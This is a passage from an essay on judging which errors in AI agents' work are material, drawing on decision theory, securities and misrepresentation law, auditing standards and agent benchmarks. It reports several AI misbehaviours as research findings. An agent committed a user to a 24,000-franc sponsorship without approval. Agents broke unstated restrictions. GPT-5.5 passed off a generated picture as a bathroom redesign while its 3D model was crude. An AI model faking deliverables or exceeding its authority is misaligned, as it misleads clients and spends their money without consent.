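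The result depends on which costs are possible. If the agent learns that the cost is between $350,000 and $450,000, the expected loss in case A falls to zero and the loss in case B rises to $8,000, so case B is again the worse of the two.

At any cost where the error in case A or case B does harm, the error in case C does more. Ehm and colleagues look for this pattern by plotting each forecast's average loss at every possible cost. If one forecast does at least as well as another at every cost, anyone facing this kind of choice can prefer it without knowing the cost. A reviewer with limited time could therefore correct case C first, but would need to know more about the cost to choose between A and B.

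### Why the law asks about deliberation

The reversal between cases A and B helps explain why the U.S. Supreme Court did not require proof in *TSC* that a missing fact would have changed a vote. Shareholders are like principals whose costs the document's author does not know. A TSC shareholder who would sell for any premium would vote the same way whether the premium was 22 per cent or 2 per cent, but one who wanted at least 10 per cent would not. The Court endorsed an earlier description of materiality as a "significant propensity to affect the voting process", though it did not reason in terms of expected loss. An error can have that propensity even if it leaves a particular decision unchanged.

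A principal who knows that the launch costs $400,000 would still want to hear about the error in case A. At the reported revenue, the launch would make a profit even if its cost more than doubled, but at the true revenue it would make a loss if the cost rose by more than half. A careful principal would check the cost estimate more closely before going ahead, and might also use the forecast for a purpose nobody foresaw. I would call the error material for these reasons, even though its decision loss is zero.

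Case B is harder because the error changes the decision, which is normally a strong sign of materiality, but the loss is small. The loss is small because launching and not launching are nearly equally good, and a principal who understands how rough revenue forecasts are would treat both $380,000 and $420,000 as close to break-even. I think most principals would still want the correction, because it turns an expected profit into an expected loss. If the choice were between two suppliers whose prices differed by a few dollars, I doubt anyone would care. Decision loss can rank errors, but it does not determine how large a loss a reasonable user would consider important.

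### When nobody knows the utilities

For many decisions, the agent needs only the break-even point, such as the cost of the launch, and it can ask for that. It doesn't need the principal's full utility function, which principals rarely know themselves and agents know even less about.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when an agent should ask the user a question. The agent estimates how much an answer would improve its choice on average, and asks if that gain outweighs the burden on the user. In tests that included guessing games, medical diagnosis and shopping, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But the researchers set some of the stakes themselves, awarding 10 points for a correct diagnosis and 1 for guessing an animal. The results are therefore better evidence that agents can use stakes they are given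 than that they can find out what is at stake for a real principal.

Tang and colleagues tested whether agents ask about the facts that matter. They paired many of the facts that change the best plan with similar-sounding facts that don't. For example, the rule that the first vehicle must return by 10:00, which affects the plan, was paired with a rule that the second must return by 10:40, which has no effect. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 per cent of the lookalikes. On the largest set of tasks, the difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the models, asked roughly 11 questions per task on that set and still learned only 37 per cent of the facts that mattered.

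The agent's main problem was getting the facts it needed to plan. On a scale where 0 is the best possible plan and 1 is a plan nobody could carry out, GPT-6.1 Sol's first plans had an average loss of 0.03 when it had all the facts and 0.60 when it had to ask for them. However, the test allowed only questions about specific objects, so an agent could not ask what else it should know, a question a real principal could answer. But real principals may not volunteer much. When 19 people played the principal, 43 per cent of their replies to a wrong plan did not state the fact that would have corrected it.

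Asking is less practical when a deliverable has many readers. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts of yes-or-no events for users whose utilities the forecaster does not know. It proves that optimizing forecasts for any single score, including squared error, cannot guarantee a small loss for every user. It proposes judging forecasts by the largest loss they could cause across a wide range of users. This suits a published forecast better than a memo to one director, because the worst case may be far from anything the director is considering.

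Money is also an imperfect measure of utility. A loss of $300,000 might be a nuisance to one company and ruin another. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, when departments of a risk-averse company face separate decisions, the information that adds most to a department's expected utility is not always the information the department would pay most for. The two rankings are sure to agree only if utility rises in proportion to money. The paper advises against using gains in expected utility for such comparisons, which suggests that a company ranking errors from several departments should compare how much each department would pay to avoid its own.

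### When nobody optimises the decision

Many principals follow a rule of thumb or trust their instincts rather than calculate, or they misread the report. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that the value of information assumes people use a signal as well as possible, but that in practice they may misinterpret an AI system's advice or give it too much or too little weight.

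The calculation can allow for this if it compares the principal's actual choice with the one the same principal would have made from a correct deliverable, whether or not that was the best choice. The principal also doesn't have to maximise an average. Boncompte Pons (2018) recounts that in 1967 Szaniawski worked out the value of perfect information for several other decision rules, including choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

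But this change can make a decision loss negative. Suppose the principal launches only if forecast revenue is at least twice the cost, or $800,000. In case A, the correct figure of $600,000 would have stopped the launch. With the erroneous figure of $900,000, the launch goes ahead and the company makes $200,000 it would otherwise have missed. A reasonable principal would still want to know about the error, because the rule was meant to leave a margin for things going wrong and the launch went ahead without that margin. An error can therefore be material even if the company profits from it. Case B becomes harmless under the same rule, because neither figure reaches $800,000.

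### When an error wrongs someone without changing a choice

Suppose the launch report also states, falsely, that the sales manager invented last year's figures. The principal launches either way, so the decision loss is zero, but the statement is unfair to the manager and could ruin their career.

One reply is that the principal will probably make other decisions about the manager, such as whether to promote them, and the statement could easily change those. Another is that including the manager's interests in the utility function would produce a loss above zero, but only because someone had already decided that the falsehood was wrong and how much it should count.

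Securities law also looks beyond outcomes. A shareholder misled by a false statement has lost the informed choice that the rule in *TSC* is meant to protect, even if they would have voted the same way anyway. A principal who launches for a false reason has also lost an informed choice, which is another reason to ask what would matter in deliberation.

But this argument does not apply to the sales manager, who is not a user of the report and has no decision to make. I think the objection succeeds here. A reviewer needs a separate check for harm to people other than the principal, and that check should not depend on the principal's decision.

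## Decisions the principal has not yet made

A reviewer can check the bakery's memo on the day it arrives, but the director may not sign the lease for weeks, and a colleague may open the memo next year for another purpose. The reviewer therefore has to judge the memo's errors by decisions no one has made yet.

Materiality is easier to judge when the brief states the decision, such as whether to renew the lease or hire a carrier at £6.20 a delivery, because the reviewer can work out which errors could change it. If the principal asks only for the depot's cost per delivery, the reviewer can still foresee the likely decisions. A bakery that wants this figure is probably thinking of closing the depot, changing its delivery charge or bargaining with a carrier, and an error is material if it would be important to any of these. Errors are harder to judge when the work is reused in a way nobody foresaw,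 because there is no decision to judge them by when the agent hands over the work.

A possible use of the work can make an error material even if it isn't probable, as long as enough is at stake, as with the merger talks in *Basic*. But the reviewer has to limit which uses to consider, since almost any figure could matter to somebody.

### Judging an error without hindsight

Suppose the memo's appendix gives the vans' average load as 600 kilograms when the correct figure is 900. The error has no bearing on the lease. Eight months later the bakery's fleet manager finds the memo and relies on the wrong figure to hire ten vans that can carry 800 kilograms each. The vans are too small, and the bakery pays £15,000 to exchange them. This loss does not by itself show that the error was material when the memo was written.

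American securities law generally avoids this kind of reasoning. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine Company Inc* (1995), shareholders sued an engine maker that had issued optimistic press releases while its warranty repair costs were rising. Judge Kanne wrote that the securities laws typically do not act as a "Monday Morning Quarterback", a fan who criticises the weekend's football once the result is known. As with the bakery's stale data, later luck, good or bad, does not change the verdict. A forecast can create liability only if the company made it in bad faith or without a reasonable basis.

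The load figure was false on the day of delivery, and the warning about hindsight doesn't change that. Whether the error was material depends on what a competent reader could have expected at the time, not on the £15,000. If the memo recommended keeping the depot and the hire contract on the vans was about to expire, someone was likely to use the load figure to choose the next vans, so the error was material. If the bakery had just bought a new fleet, the error probably wasn't material.

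Courts ignore later events partly to be fair to a speaker who could not have known about them. An agent has no such claim to fairness, but the bakery has a practical reason to follow the same rule. It will use its record of past errors to decide what to check in future. If it marks an error as material whenever money was lost, and as minor whenever luck prevented a loss, the record will mostly reflect luck. The bakery can still learn from the vans, because it now knows that the fleet manager takes figures from appendices, which makes the next such use foreseeable.

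### Who should correct it

An error that was minor at delivery may still need correcting later. Securities lawyers distinguish two duties a company might have after making a statement. Under a duty to correct, a company that made a statement about the past or present, believing it, and then discovers it was false when made must correct it within a reasonable time. A duty to update would apply when later events make a forecast out of date. Judge Kanne's court declined to recognise a duty to update, although some lawyers and judges have argued for one.

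The same court illustrated the difference in a later case, *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories* (2001). Abbott filed its annual report on 9 March 1999, and the US drug regulator sent it a threatening letter on 17 March. Shareholders argued that Abbott should have corrected the report. Judge Easterbrook answered that a company can correct a statement only if it was incorrect when made. If the report had put the previous year's income at $500 million when it was $400 million, Abbott would have had to fix it. But if the report had forecast $125 million for the next quarter and Abbott then earned $100 million, Abbott would have had nothing to correct.

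By this standard the bakery should correct the 600 kilograms, but a rise in orders after delivery would call only for an update. The comparison is weaker here because Easterbrook drew a sharp line between correcting and updating on the grounds that American companies report at fixed intervals, so the next report brings investors up to date. A one-off memo has no later report to do this. The agent can partly make up for that by stating the point at which its advice would change. If the memo says that the £6.20 carrier stops being cheaper at 150,000 orders a year, the director can notice when orders pass that number.

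Auditing has more detailed rules about who must tell whom. The PCAOB's *AS 2905*, a standard from the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, covers facts an auditor discovers after signing a report. The auditor must act if the information is reliable, the facts existed at the date of the report and would have affected it, and people relying or likely to rely on the accounts would consider the facts important. The auditor judges reliance at the time of the discovery, taking into account how long ago the accounts came out. Under this condition, the memo would need a correction once the fleet manager starts to rely on it, even though the lease is long settled.

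An auditor who decides to act begins by advising the client to inform readers of the accounts. If the client refuses, the auditor notifies each member of the board, then regulators and any readers the auditor knows of. If establishing the size of the problem will take a long investigation, the client should immediately tell readers to stop relying on the accounts. After the report date, the auditor has to respond to problems that are discovered but has no duty to keep looking for them.

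An agent's run has usually ended by the time anyone finds the error, so the agent can't do what an auditor would. Its developer sometimes can. A developer who discovers that a software fault has been dropping filters from customers' analyses won't know who has read each memo, so the developer should tell the principals, who can tell the readers. When someone at the bakery finds the error, the bakery should make the correction itself, since it knows where the memo went. The fleet manager was separately responsible for getting the load figure checked before the bakery hired the vans, because nobody else knew about the new use.

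The principal may not know whether anyone still uses an old memo. The PCAOB's *AS 2901*, in a version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, requires auditors to respond to deficiencies in a finished audit unless it is probable that nobody is relying on the report. If the company's latest filing includes the report, that normally counts as evidence that someone is relying on it. A bakery could similarly assume that a memo in its shared folder is still in use.

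### Reports for users nobody knows

In the early 1950s David Blackwell worked out when one report is at least as useful as another to every reader, so that an author can compare the two without knowing what the readers will decide. A report here is a rule that gives, for each true state of the world, the probability of each message the reader might receive. Report B is a garbling of report A if someone who saw only A's message could produce B's from it, perhaps by rolling dice. In matrix form, B = AM, where each row of A and B lists the message probabilities in one state, and M gives the probability of turning each of A's messages into each of B's, which is the same in every state. Blackwell proved that A gives every reader at least as much expected utility as B, whatever their beliefs, options and preferences, if and only if B is a garbling of A.

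Suppose demand for bread next month will be low, normal or high. A full report gives the level, a second report states only whether demand will be high, and a third states only whether it will be low. Anyone with the full report can work out the other two, so it is at least as good for every reader. But no one can reliably work out either partial report from the other, because "not high" could mean low or normal, and "not low" could mean normal or high. A manager deciding whether to hire a spare van wants to know whether demand will be high, while one deciding whether to cancel a shift wants to know whether it will be low.

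A report with random mistakes is also a garbling of the accurate version, so no reader who uses information well would prefer it. But the theorem assumes readers know how often the mistakes occur and allow for them. Readers who trust a report with an error they haven't noticed can end up worse off than if they had no report.

In many pairs of reports, as in the pair about high and low demand, neither report is a garbling of the other. From this, Demski (1973) concluded in *The general impossibility of normative accounting standards* that no set of accounting standards can identify the most preferred way of reporting for every user without considering that user's own beliefs and preferences. A standard that always ranked the high-demand report first would fail the manager who is planning shifts. By the same reasoning, no fixed list of serious and minor errors can be right for every use of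 a deliverable.

Later results include guarantees for whole classes of users at once, at least for forecasts. In an example adapted from Kleinberg and colleagues, an agent predicts whether each of 100 deliveries will be late, and 50 of them are. For each delivery, the bakery can warn the customer or stay silent. It gains 9 points for warning about a late delivery and loses 9 for failing to. If the delivery is on time, it loses 1 point for warning and gains 1 for staying silent. The bakery should therefore warn whenever the chance of lateness is above 10 per cent.

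| Forecasts | Total squared error | Calibration error | Bakery's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 25 | 0 | 400 |
| 0% or 100%, right for 40 of the 50 late and 40 of the 50 punctual deliveries | 20 | 20 | 300 |
| 20% where the row above has 0%, 80% where it has 100% | 16 | 0 | 400 |

The confident forecasts have a smaller squared error than a constant 50 per cent, but they lose the bakery 100 points because it stays silent about ten deliveries that turn out late. The problem is that the forecasts are poorly calibrated. For each probability the agent uses, calibration error measures the gap between the number of late deliveries that probability implies and the number that occurred, then adds up the gaps. The agent forecast 100 per cent 50 times and 40 of those deliveries were late, a gap of 10. It forecast 0 per cent 50 times and 10 were late, also a gap of 10.

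Kleinberg and colleagues define a user's regret as what the user would have earned by acting on the overall frequency every time, minus what they earned by following the forecasts. They prove that if payoffs lie between −1 and 1, no user's regret can exceed four times the calibration error. Dividing the bakery's points by ten puts them in this range, so its regret is 10 and the limit is 80. With the forecasts of 20 and 80 per cent, the calibration error is zero, so no user, whatever their payoffs, would have done better by acting on the overall frequency instead.

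Good calibration is enough to protect every user, but it isn't necessary. U-calibration error is the largest regret that any user with payoffs in a fixed range could have. The paper gives a forecasting method whose expected U-calibration error grows no faster than the square root of the number of forecasts, so the average regret per forecast shrinks towards zero. No method can guarantee that rate for ordinary calibration error. However, regret is measured only against someone who knows the overall frequency, which can be a low standard.

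*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) sets a more demanding comparison. It starts with a set of loss functions, each assigning a loss to every action under every outcome, and a set of rival decision rules. A predictor is an omnipredictor for the two sets if, for each loss function, a simple conversion of its predictions into actions has an expected loss almost as low as that of the best rival rule. The paper proves that a predictor qualifies if it is calibrated overall and within a rich enough collection of subgroups, provided that the losses are convex (each further step from the best action adds at least as much loss as the last) and do not change too abruptly. The guarantee can fail for other losses, and matching the best rival rule is not much help if all the rival rules are bad.

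One motivating example is a test for an infectious disease. The same probability of infection might be low enough for someone to go for a walk but too high for them to work a shift in a nursing home. If the agent reports the probability, each reader can apply their own threshold, but "probably not infected" doesn't tell the nursing home whether the risk is low enough for a shift.

A single estimate of a quantity may not be enough. Suppose a market stall sells nothing on 40 per cent of days, and on the rest sells between 80 and 100 per cent of its stock, with every share in that range equally likely. A reader should plan for the mean, 54 per cent, if their losses rise with the square of the error, and for the median, about 83 per cent, if their losses rise in proportion to the error. Gopalan and colleagues use this distribution, although they print the mean as 0.45, and point out that neither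 number can be worked out from the other.

An agent that doesn't know how its work will be used should therefore give probabilities where it can and keep the detail readers need to make their own summaries. For the bakery, that could mean a file of monthly orders with the cancelled ones marked. The file belongs in an attachment because these theorems ignore the time spent reading, and the director's time is limited.

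### Asking what the work is for

The agent can often avoid the problem by asking about the decision before it starts. There is good evidence that fuller briefs lead to better work, but less evidence that naming the decision helps. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations. In a side experiment, they cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their original length on average, and expert graders found that GPT-5's work got worse. The cuts removed directions to the data, advice on how to approach the task and formatting details, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of leaving out the decision.

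*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed one kind of information at a time from the instructions for 48 computer tasks. With complete instructions, the agents succeeded in 76.5 per cent of runs. When the instructions left out the goal or the required deliverable, they succeeded in 12.5 per cent. When the instructions left out only the restrictions on what the agents were allowed to do, they finished the work about as often as with complete instructions but broke a restriction every time. The agents seldom asked questions, and nobody replied when they did. An agent has little reason to ask about a restriction it doesn't know exists, and *AM-Bench* estimates that full answers would have raised success to only 3.2 per cent when restrictions were missing, compared with 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing.

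A missing goal is a bigger gap than a missing decision, since an agent can know that it must produce a cost per delivery without knowing why. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied smaller gaps in questions to agents that search for sources and write long reports. Removing the scope of a question, such as its period or population, or blurring its technical terms made the reports less useful for the original question. Removing the user's stated criteria and preferences, the category closest to the intended use, usually had a smaller effect. The citations did not become significantly less accurate in any of these conditions, so a reviewer who checked only the sources would have missed that the reports, though well supported, answered a somewhat different question. The agents most often showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did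 notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on.

Agents can learn to ask better questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a picture of a family at breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the agent should ask about the table before the food. The paper describes a small model trained to question simulated users about details missing from their image requests. In a study with 76 people, the model helped them get closer to a target picture with fewer questions and in less time. But training rewarded the model for recovering missing details, so it learned to ask about the table or the food and not what the picture was for, even though that one answer could settle many details at once.

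### When the principal does not know either

One objection is that principals often don't know in advance what they will need to decide. The bakery's director may want the depot's cost in order to find out whether there is anything to decide. Wen and colleagues collected 203 cases in which three junior researchers reworded a question after seeing an agent's answer. In 176 of them, the final question included information missing from the first. The sample includes only cases in which the question changed, so it doesn't show how common this is, but it suggests that some people work out what they need by reading an inadequate answer.

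In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between freelance programmers and their clients on 100 software jobs worth at least $4,000 each. Where requirements emerged after the initial request, on average 69 per cent of them came up in the first quarter of the conversation. Early questions could have covered most of the missing requirements, but the rest emerged later, some perhaps because the client had not thought of them before.

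The objection is strongest against a broad question such as "What will you use this for?" *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies programming agents, argues that a question is useful only if the user can answer it and it improves the result. A director with no settled plan may still be able to say which options are open, what cost would make the depot worth closing, and who else will receive the memo. If even these questions get no answer, the agent can send a short first version, as long as the director can easily ask for another. The reviewer can then judge its errors by the decisions a director in that position would usually face.

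Questions could not have revealed the fleet manager's plan, because it did not exist yet. But a reviewer can record which decision each judgement assumes. The reviewer could have written "not checked, not needed for the lease" beside the load figure in a few seconds, and the fleet manager would have seen the note before hiring the vans.

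## Who counts as the reasonable user

The bakery's director is a real person, and both the agent and the reviewer can ask what the director cares about. Securities law has to imagine a shareholder because no court can question them all, but that reason doesn't apply here. The argument for judging an agent's errors by an imaginary reader anyway has three premises:

1. Principals leave most of what they care about unstated.
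2. Whoever does the work needs a standard to follow before handing it over.
3. After a loss, a principal can claim that any error was important, so claims made with hindsight need some limit.

If these premises are true, the agent and the reviewer should ask what a reasonable person in the director's position would find important. But each premise is open to objection.

Asking principals what they prefer is often the best course, but the depot memo depends on dozens of assumptions and the director will answer only a few questions. The agent therefore still needs the reasonable-user test to decide which questions to ask, based on what directors generally care about.

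A written checklist could also give the agent a standard in advance, and a clearer one. But a checklist covers only what its author thought of. The gun contract in *Escobar*, for example, omits the requirement that the guns shoot, but a contractor who pictured a sensible buyer would know that they must.

Hindsight isn't a problem if someone checks the memo before the director acts, because there is no loss yet and the director can say whether the age of the data matters. After a loss it is a problem, and imagining a reasonable user only partly solves it, because a reviewer who knows that the wrong load figure cost £15,000 may easily believe that any sensible director would have cared about it.

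The argument therefore supports using the reasonable user as a default when the principal has said nothing, but it does not justify ignoring what the principal has said.

### Tests with two limbs

The law of misrepresentation already considers both a hypothetical reasonable person and the actual recipient of a statement. vLex's *Materiality of the Representation* sets out the objective and subjective tests in section 538(2) of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. Under the objective test, a matter is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it when deciding what to do. Under the subjective test, it is also material if the maker of the statement knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient regards it as important or is likely to.

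Thomas (2016) noted in *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States* (*Escobar*) that American contract law has a similar rule. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Materiality* (2016) gives the example of a seller who honestly but wrongly says a house dates from 1922 instead of 1923. The mistake is immaterial unless the seller knew the buyer had a sentimental or other reason for wanting a house built in 1922.

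In the UK Supreme Court's lead judgment in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, Kerr and Reed (2015) adopted a two-limb test for medical risks. Nadine Montgomery, who gave birth in 1999, was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which makes large babies more likely. Diabetic mothers had a 9 to 10 per cent risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. The risk of nerve damage to the baby's arm was about one in 500, and the risk of brain damage or death was lower. Montgomery's obstetrician did not mention the risk of dystocia because she thought most women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean section, which she believed was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck, his oxygen supply failed during the 12 minutes it took to deliver him, and he has cerebral palsy.

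The Scottish courts had asked whether a responsible body of doctors would also have kept quiet. Experts testified that some would, and Montgomery lost. Kerr and Reed rejected that test. They reasoned that doctors are the experts on how likely an injury is, but the patient should decide how much risk to accept, partly on non-medical grounds. Under their test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or reasonably should know that this particular patient would. The second part comes from an Australian case, *Rogers v Whitaker*. The patient in that case was already blind in one eye, so a risk of blindness in the other meant more to her than to most people, and she had asked anxiously about the risks.

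*Montgomery* also suggests a way to deal with hindsight. The trial judge suspected that hindsight had influenced Montgomery's evidence that she would have chosen a caesarean. Kerr and Reed relied mainly on the obstetrician, who had testified that any diabetic patient told of the risk would have asked for a caesarean. A reviewer investigating a loss can look for evidence that doesn't depend on the principal's memory, such as the brief or earlier emails.

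A medical risk is not an error, and a patient's control over her own body matters more than a director's control over a lease. But an agent could make the same mistake as the obstetrician, for example by leaving out a carrier's two missed deliveries because the director might overreact. Kerr and Reed allow a doctor to withhold a risk if disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health, but not in order to prevent a choice the doctor disagrees with.

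### An unusual concern

Suppose the director writes in the brief that, for religious reasons, the bakery must not hire a carrier that works on Sundays. The agent writes in its memo that the carrier doesn't work on Sundays, but it does, for other customers. Most directors would not care, because the bakery delivers only Monday to Saturday. The error is still material under the subjective limb, because the agent has read the brief and the director would reject the carrier on learning the truth.

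The misspelt street name, by contrast, is not a material error, even if the agent disobeyed an instruction in making it. Suppose the street is named after the director's grandfather, and the director told the agent to spell it correctly. The director may be more annoyed by this error than by any other in the memo. But under section 538, materiality depends on what is important to the recipient's choice of action, and the spelling has no bearing on the lease.

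If the director never mentions Sundays, the false statement about the carrier is not material under either limb, although it matters to the director just as much. Section 538 and *Montgomery* help courts decide who is liable, and it would be unfair to hold people liable for ignoring a concern they could not have known about. The subjective limb therefore partly tests fault rather than materiality. A reviewer who knows the director's views should correct the statement whether or not the agent knew them. What the agent knew matters when the bakery decides whether to improve the agent or the brief.

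The simplest solution for an agent's deliverable is to treat the principal's known concerns as part of their position. The reasonable user is then a competent operations director who has ruled out Sunday carriers.

It is harder to say what an agent should be aware of, because it may have access to years of the director's email. Austin, in *Modifying Montgomery*, reports a similar criticism that the medical test leaves unclear which factors count under each limb. For an agent, the brief, the conversation and any files the principal told it to use should surely count. A remark about Sundays in a six-year-old email probably shouldn't, unless the agent came across it while doing the task.

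The subjective limb can only add to the list of material errors. If the director says the age of the data doesn't matter, the objective limb still covers it, because other directors would care. Kerr and Reed let patients decline to hear about risks if they make their wishes clear, and a director could decline a warning in the same way. But the director can decline it only for their own decision, because a colleague who opens the memo next year has not agreed to do without it.

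### The reasonable agent

Medical Protection's *New judgment on patient consent* describes *Montgomery* as a move from the "reasonable doctor" to the "reasonable patient". For AI agents, *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) focuses on developers instead, suggesting a "Reasonable Agent" standard to define the care they owe. A system meets this standard if it asks for confirmation before high-risk actions, shows its sources and uncertainty, periodically checks that its work still fits the user's goals, and keeps tamper-evident logs. Yao argues that a court can check for these features without the technical expertise it would need to judge the system's outputs.

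This standard and the reasonable-user test can give opposite results. An agent with all four features could still make a material error, such as dropping the filter on cancelled orders, while one that keeps no logs could write a flawless memo.

In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Under the reasonable-user test, the commitment is material if a person in his position would think it important, and such a person plainly would, since the man could not pay. Yao instead asks whether the agent should have stopped to get the man's approval.

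Yao requires confirmation for acts that are "financially material". A sum of 24,000 francs might ruin one user and be routine for another, so a developer has to imagine a reasonable user before setting the limit.

### What the reader can be expected to know

Auditors have a more detailed description of their reader than the courts do. AUASB's *ASA 320 Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2015), an Australian standard that conforms to the international standard ISA 320, lets auditors make four assumptions about the people who use a company's accounts:

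- They have a reasonable knowledge of business and accounting, and will study the accounts with reasonable diligence.
- They understand that the company prepares its accounts, and the auditor checks them, only to a certain level of materiality.
- They recognise that estimates, judgements and forecasts are uncertain.
- They make reasonable economic decisions based on the accounts.

These assumptions fit some readers of an agent's work better than others. The table separates knowledge from diligence because a reader can have one without the other.

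| Assumption | Expert | Novice | Another AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the subject | Yes, within their own field | No | Often, but may not know the company |
| Reads with diligence | Partly, and may skim familiar parts | Reads, but can't check much | Reads everything, but may not check it |
| Accepts that small errors may remain | Yes | Often not | Only if the deliverable gives a margin |
| Recognises uncertainty | Yes | If the deliverable explains it | If its instructions allow for it |
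| Makes reasonable decisions | Usually | If the deliverable explains the options | Depends on its instructions |

An experienced operations director knows that no van carries 900 tonnes, so reporting such a load is a harmless error, even though it might mislead a novice. But expertise is narrow, and the same director may not know how the order database marks cancellations. The assumption that the user is diligent is weaker for a principal than for an investor, because the principal delegated the work to spend less time on it. It is fair to expect the director to read the memo and its warnings, but not to open the execution trace.

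An auditor can disregard readers who know nothing about business, but an agent whose principal is a novice can't. The reasonable user then has a novice's knowledge, so a missing explanation can be a material omission even if an expert wouldn't need it. A novice who reads that the depot costs £6.41 a delivery may also think the figure is accurate to the penny. Company accounts usually come with an auditor's report that mentions materiality, but the bakery's memo doesn't. The agent can make the figure's precision clear by adding that the true cost could be 10 pence higher or lower.

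The memo may go straight to another AI agent, such as a purchasing agent instructed to hire the carrier if the depot costs more than £6.20 a delivery. That agent will hire the carrier at £6.21 and keep the depot at £6.19, though most people would treat those figures as a tie. An error of two pence can therefore change the decision, while a warning about old data may have no effect unless the instruction covers warnings. The bakery bears the loss if the decision is wrong, so the reasonable user is still a person in the director's position. Such a person would take the purchasing agent's rule into account.

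### One reader or several

Some legal scholars doubt that the reasonable investor exists. Tom Lin has argued that real investors, who range from amateurs to institutions and trading algorithms, differ too much for one model to represent them all. David Hoffman has criticised American courts for expecting shareholders to be more rational than they are, which leaves those who don't meet that standard without protection.

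ASA 320 considers the common needs of users as a group, not the effect of an error on specific individuals, whose needs may vary widely. This is practical for accounts with thousands of readers, but it leaves some real readers worse off, as critics point out.

Lin's objection has little force if the director is the memo's only reader. It matters more if the finance director needs the cost per delivery and the fleet manager needs the van loads. No real person has the average of their needs, so the reviewer should consider each reader separately and treat an error as material if it would be important to any intended reader. (People outside the company who receive an agent's messages are a separate problem.) Auditors do something similar under ASA 320 when they set a lower threshold for a particular item in the accounts, such as the company's dealings with related parties, because smaller errors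 in it could influence users. The standard adds that auditors may find it useful to learn what the people who govern the company expect.

Hoffman's objection applies even to a single reader. A reviewer may imagine a director who studies every appendix, and then excuse an error because that director would have noticed it.

### The reasonable client in the Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used the standard of a reasonable client to test whether AI agents can do freelance work. They collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent receives the original brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned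 work. The researchers first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that work could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94 per cent of the time, but the agents failed almost every project, which made agreement easy. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5 per cent of the deliverables would agree about 95 per cent of the time. Unless the sample used to measure agreement contained unusually good work, the figure is weak evidence of how well the evaluators agree on borderline work.

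The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In the latest results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 per cent, its Opus 4.8 on 8.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 6.3 per cent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the top score in July as 16.1 per cent. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the 16.1 per cent score covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because US export controls had interrupted the test. 38 successes in all 240 projects would give 15.8 per cent. Scores for newer models don't seem to be public.

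Part of the rise may come from a second agent the researchers added, which reviews each deliverable as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. In effect, the agents now test their work on a hypothetical reader before handing it over.

The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators. It accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's deliverables, nearly three times as many as the humans did. In one project, the client wanted a redesigned bathroom, including a floor plan and realistic images. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the model to discover this, and AI judges can't yet operate the software reliably. A homeowner might not open it either, but under the reasonable-user test the fake picture is material if clients would think it important once they knew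 about it, whether or not they would have noticed it themselves.

Whether a client would accept the work is also a broader question than whether an error in it is material. A client might accept a floor plan with one wrong measurement and ask for a correction, even though the measurement is critical to anyone ordering a bath. The evaluators can also reject error-free work that looks amateurish. The index is therefore good evidence that people can judge work from a reasonable client's point of view, but it does not classify individual errors.

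The research organisation Epoch AI tested agents on its own work, so it could judge them as a real client instead of imagining one. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded them on regular tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards Epoch expects of people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. These results reflect exactly what Epoch wants, which might differ from what another employer wants.

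The evaluators in the Remote Labor Index were trained workers and subject experts, and there is some evidence that people who do such work misjudge what clients care about. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed 41 freelancers and surveyed another 100, along with 145 clients, about the use of AI in freelance work. Many clients allowed AI either for "minor" tasks only or for "major" ones too, but freelancers and clients classified tasks differently. Freelancers consistently called drafting emails minor, while clients thought it major if the email was for a customer or an employer. All the clients considered generating ideas a major task, but many freelancers thought it minor in the early stages of a project. Both groups agreed that proofreading was minor.

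Hwang and colleagues asked which tasks people may give to AI, not which errors matter, so their study is only indirect evidence about materiality. But a freelancer who considers emails minor may also underestimate how much a client would mind a mistake in one. Mazeika and colleagues could check whether their evaluators do the same by asking some real clients to grade the same deliverables.

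## Context, caveats and circumstances that outweigh size

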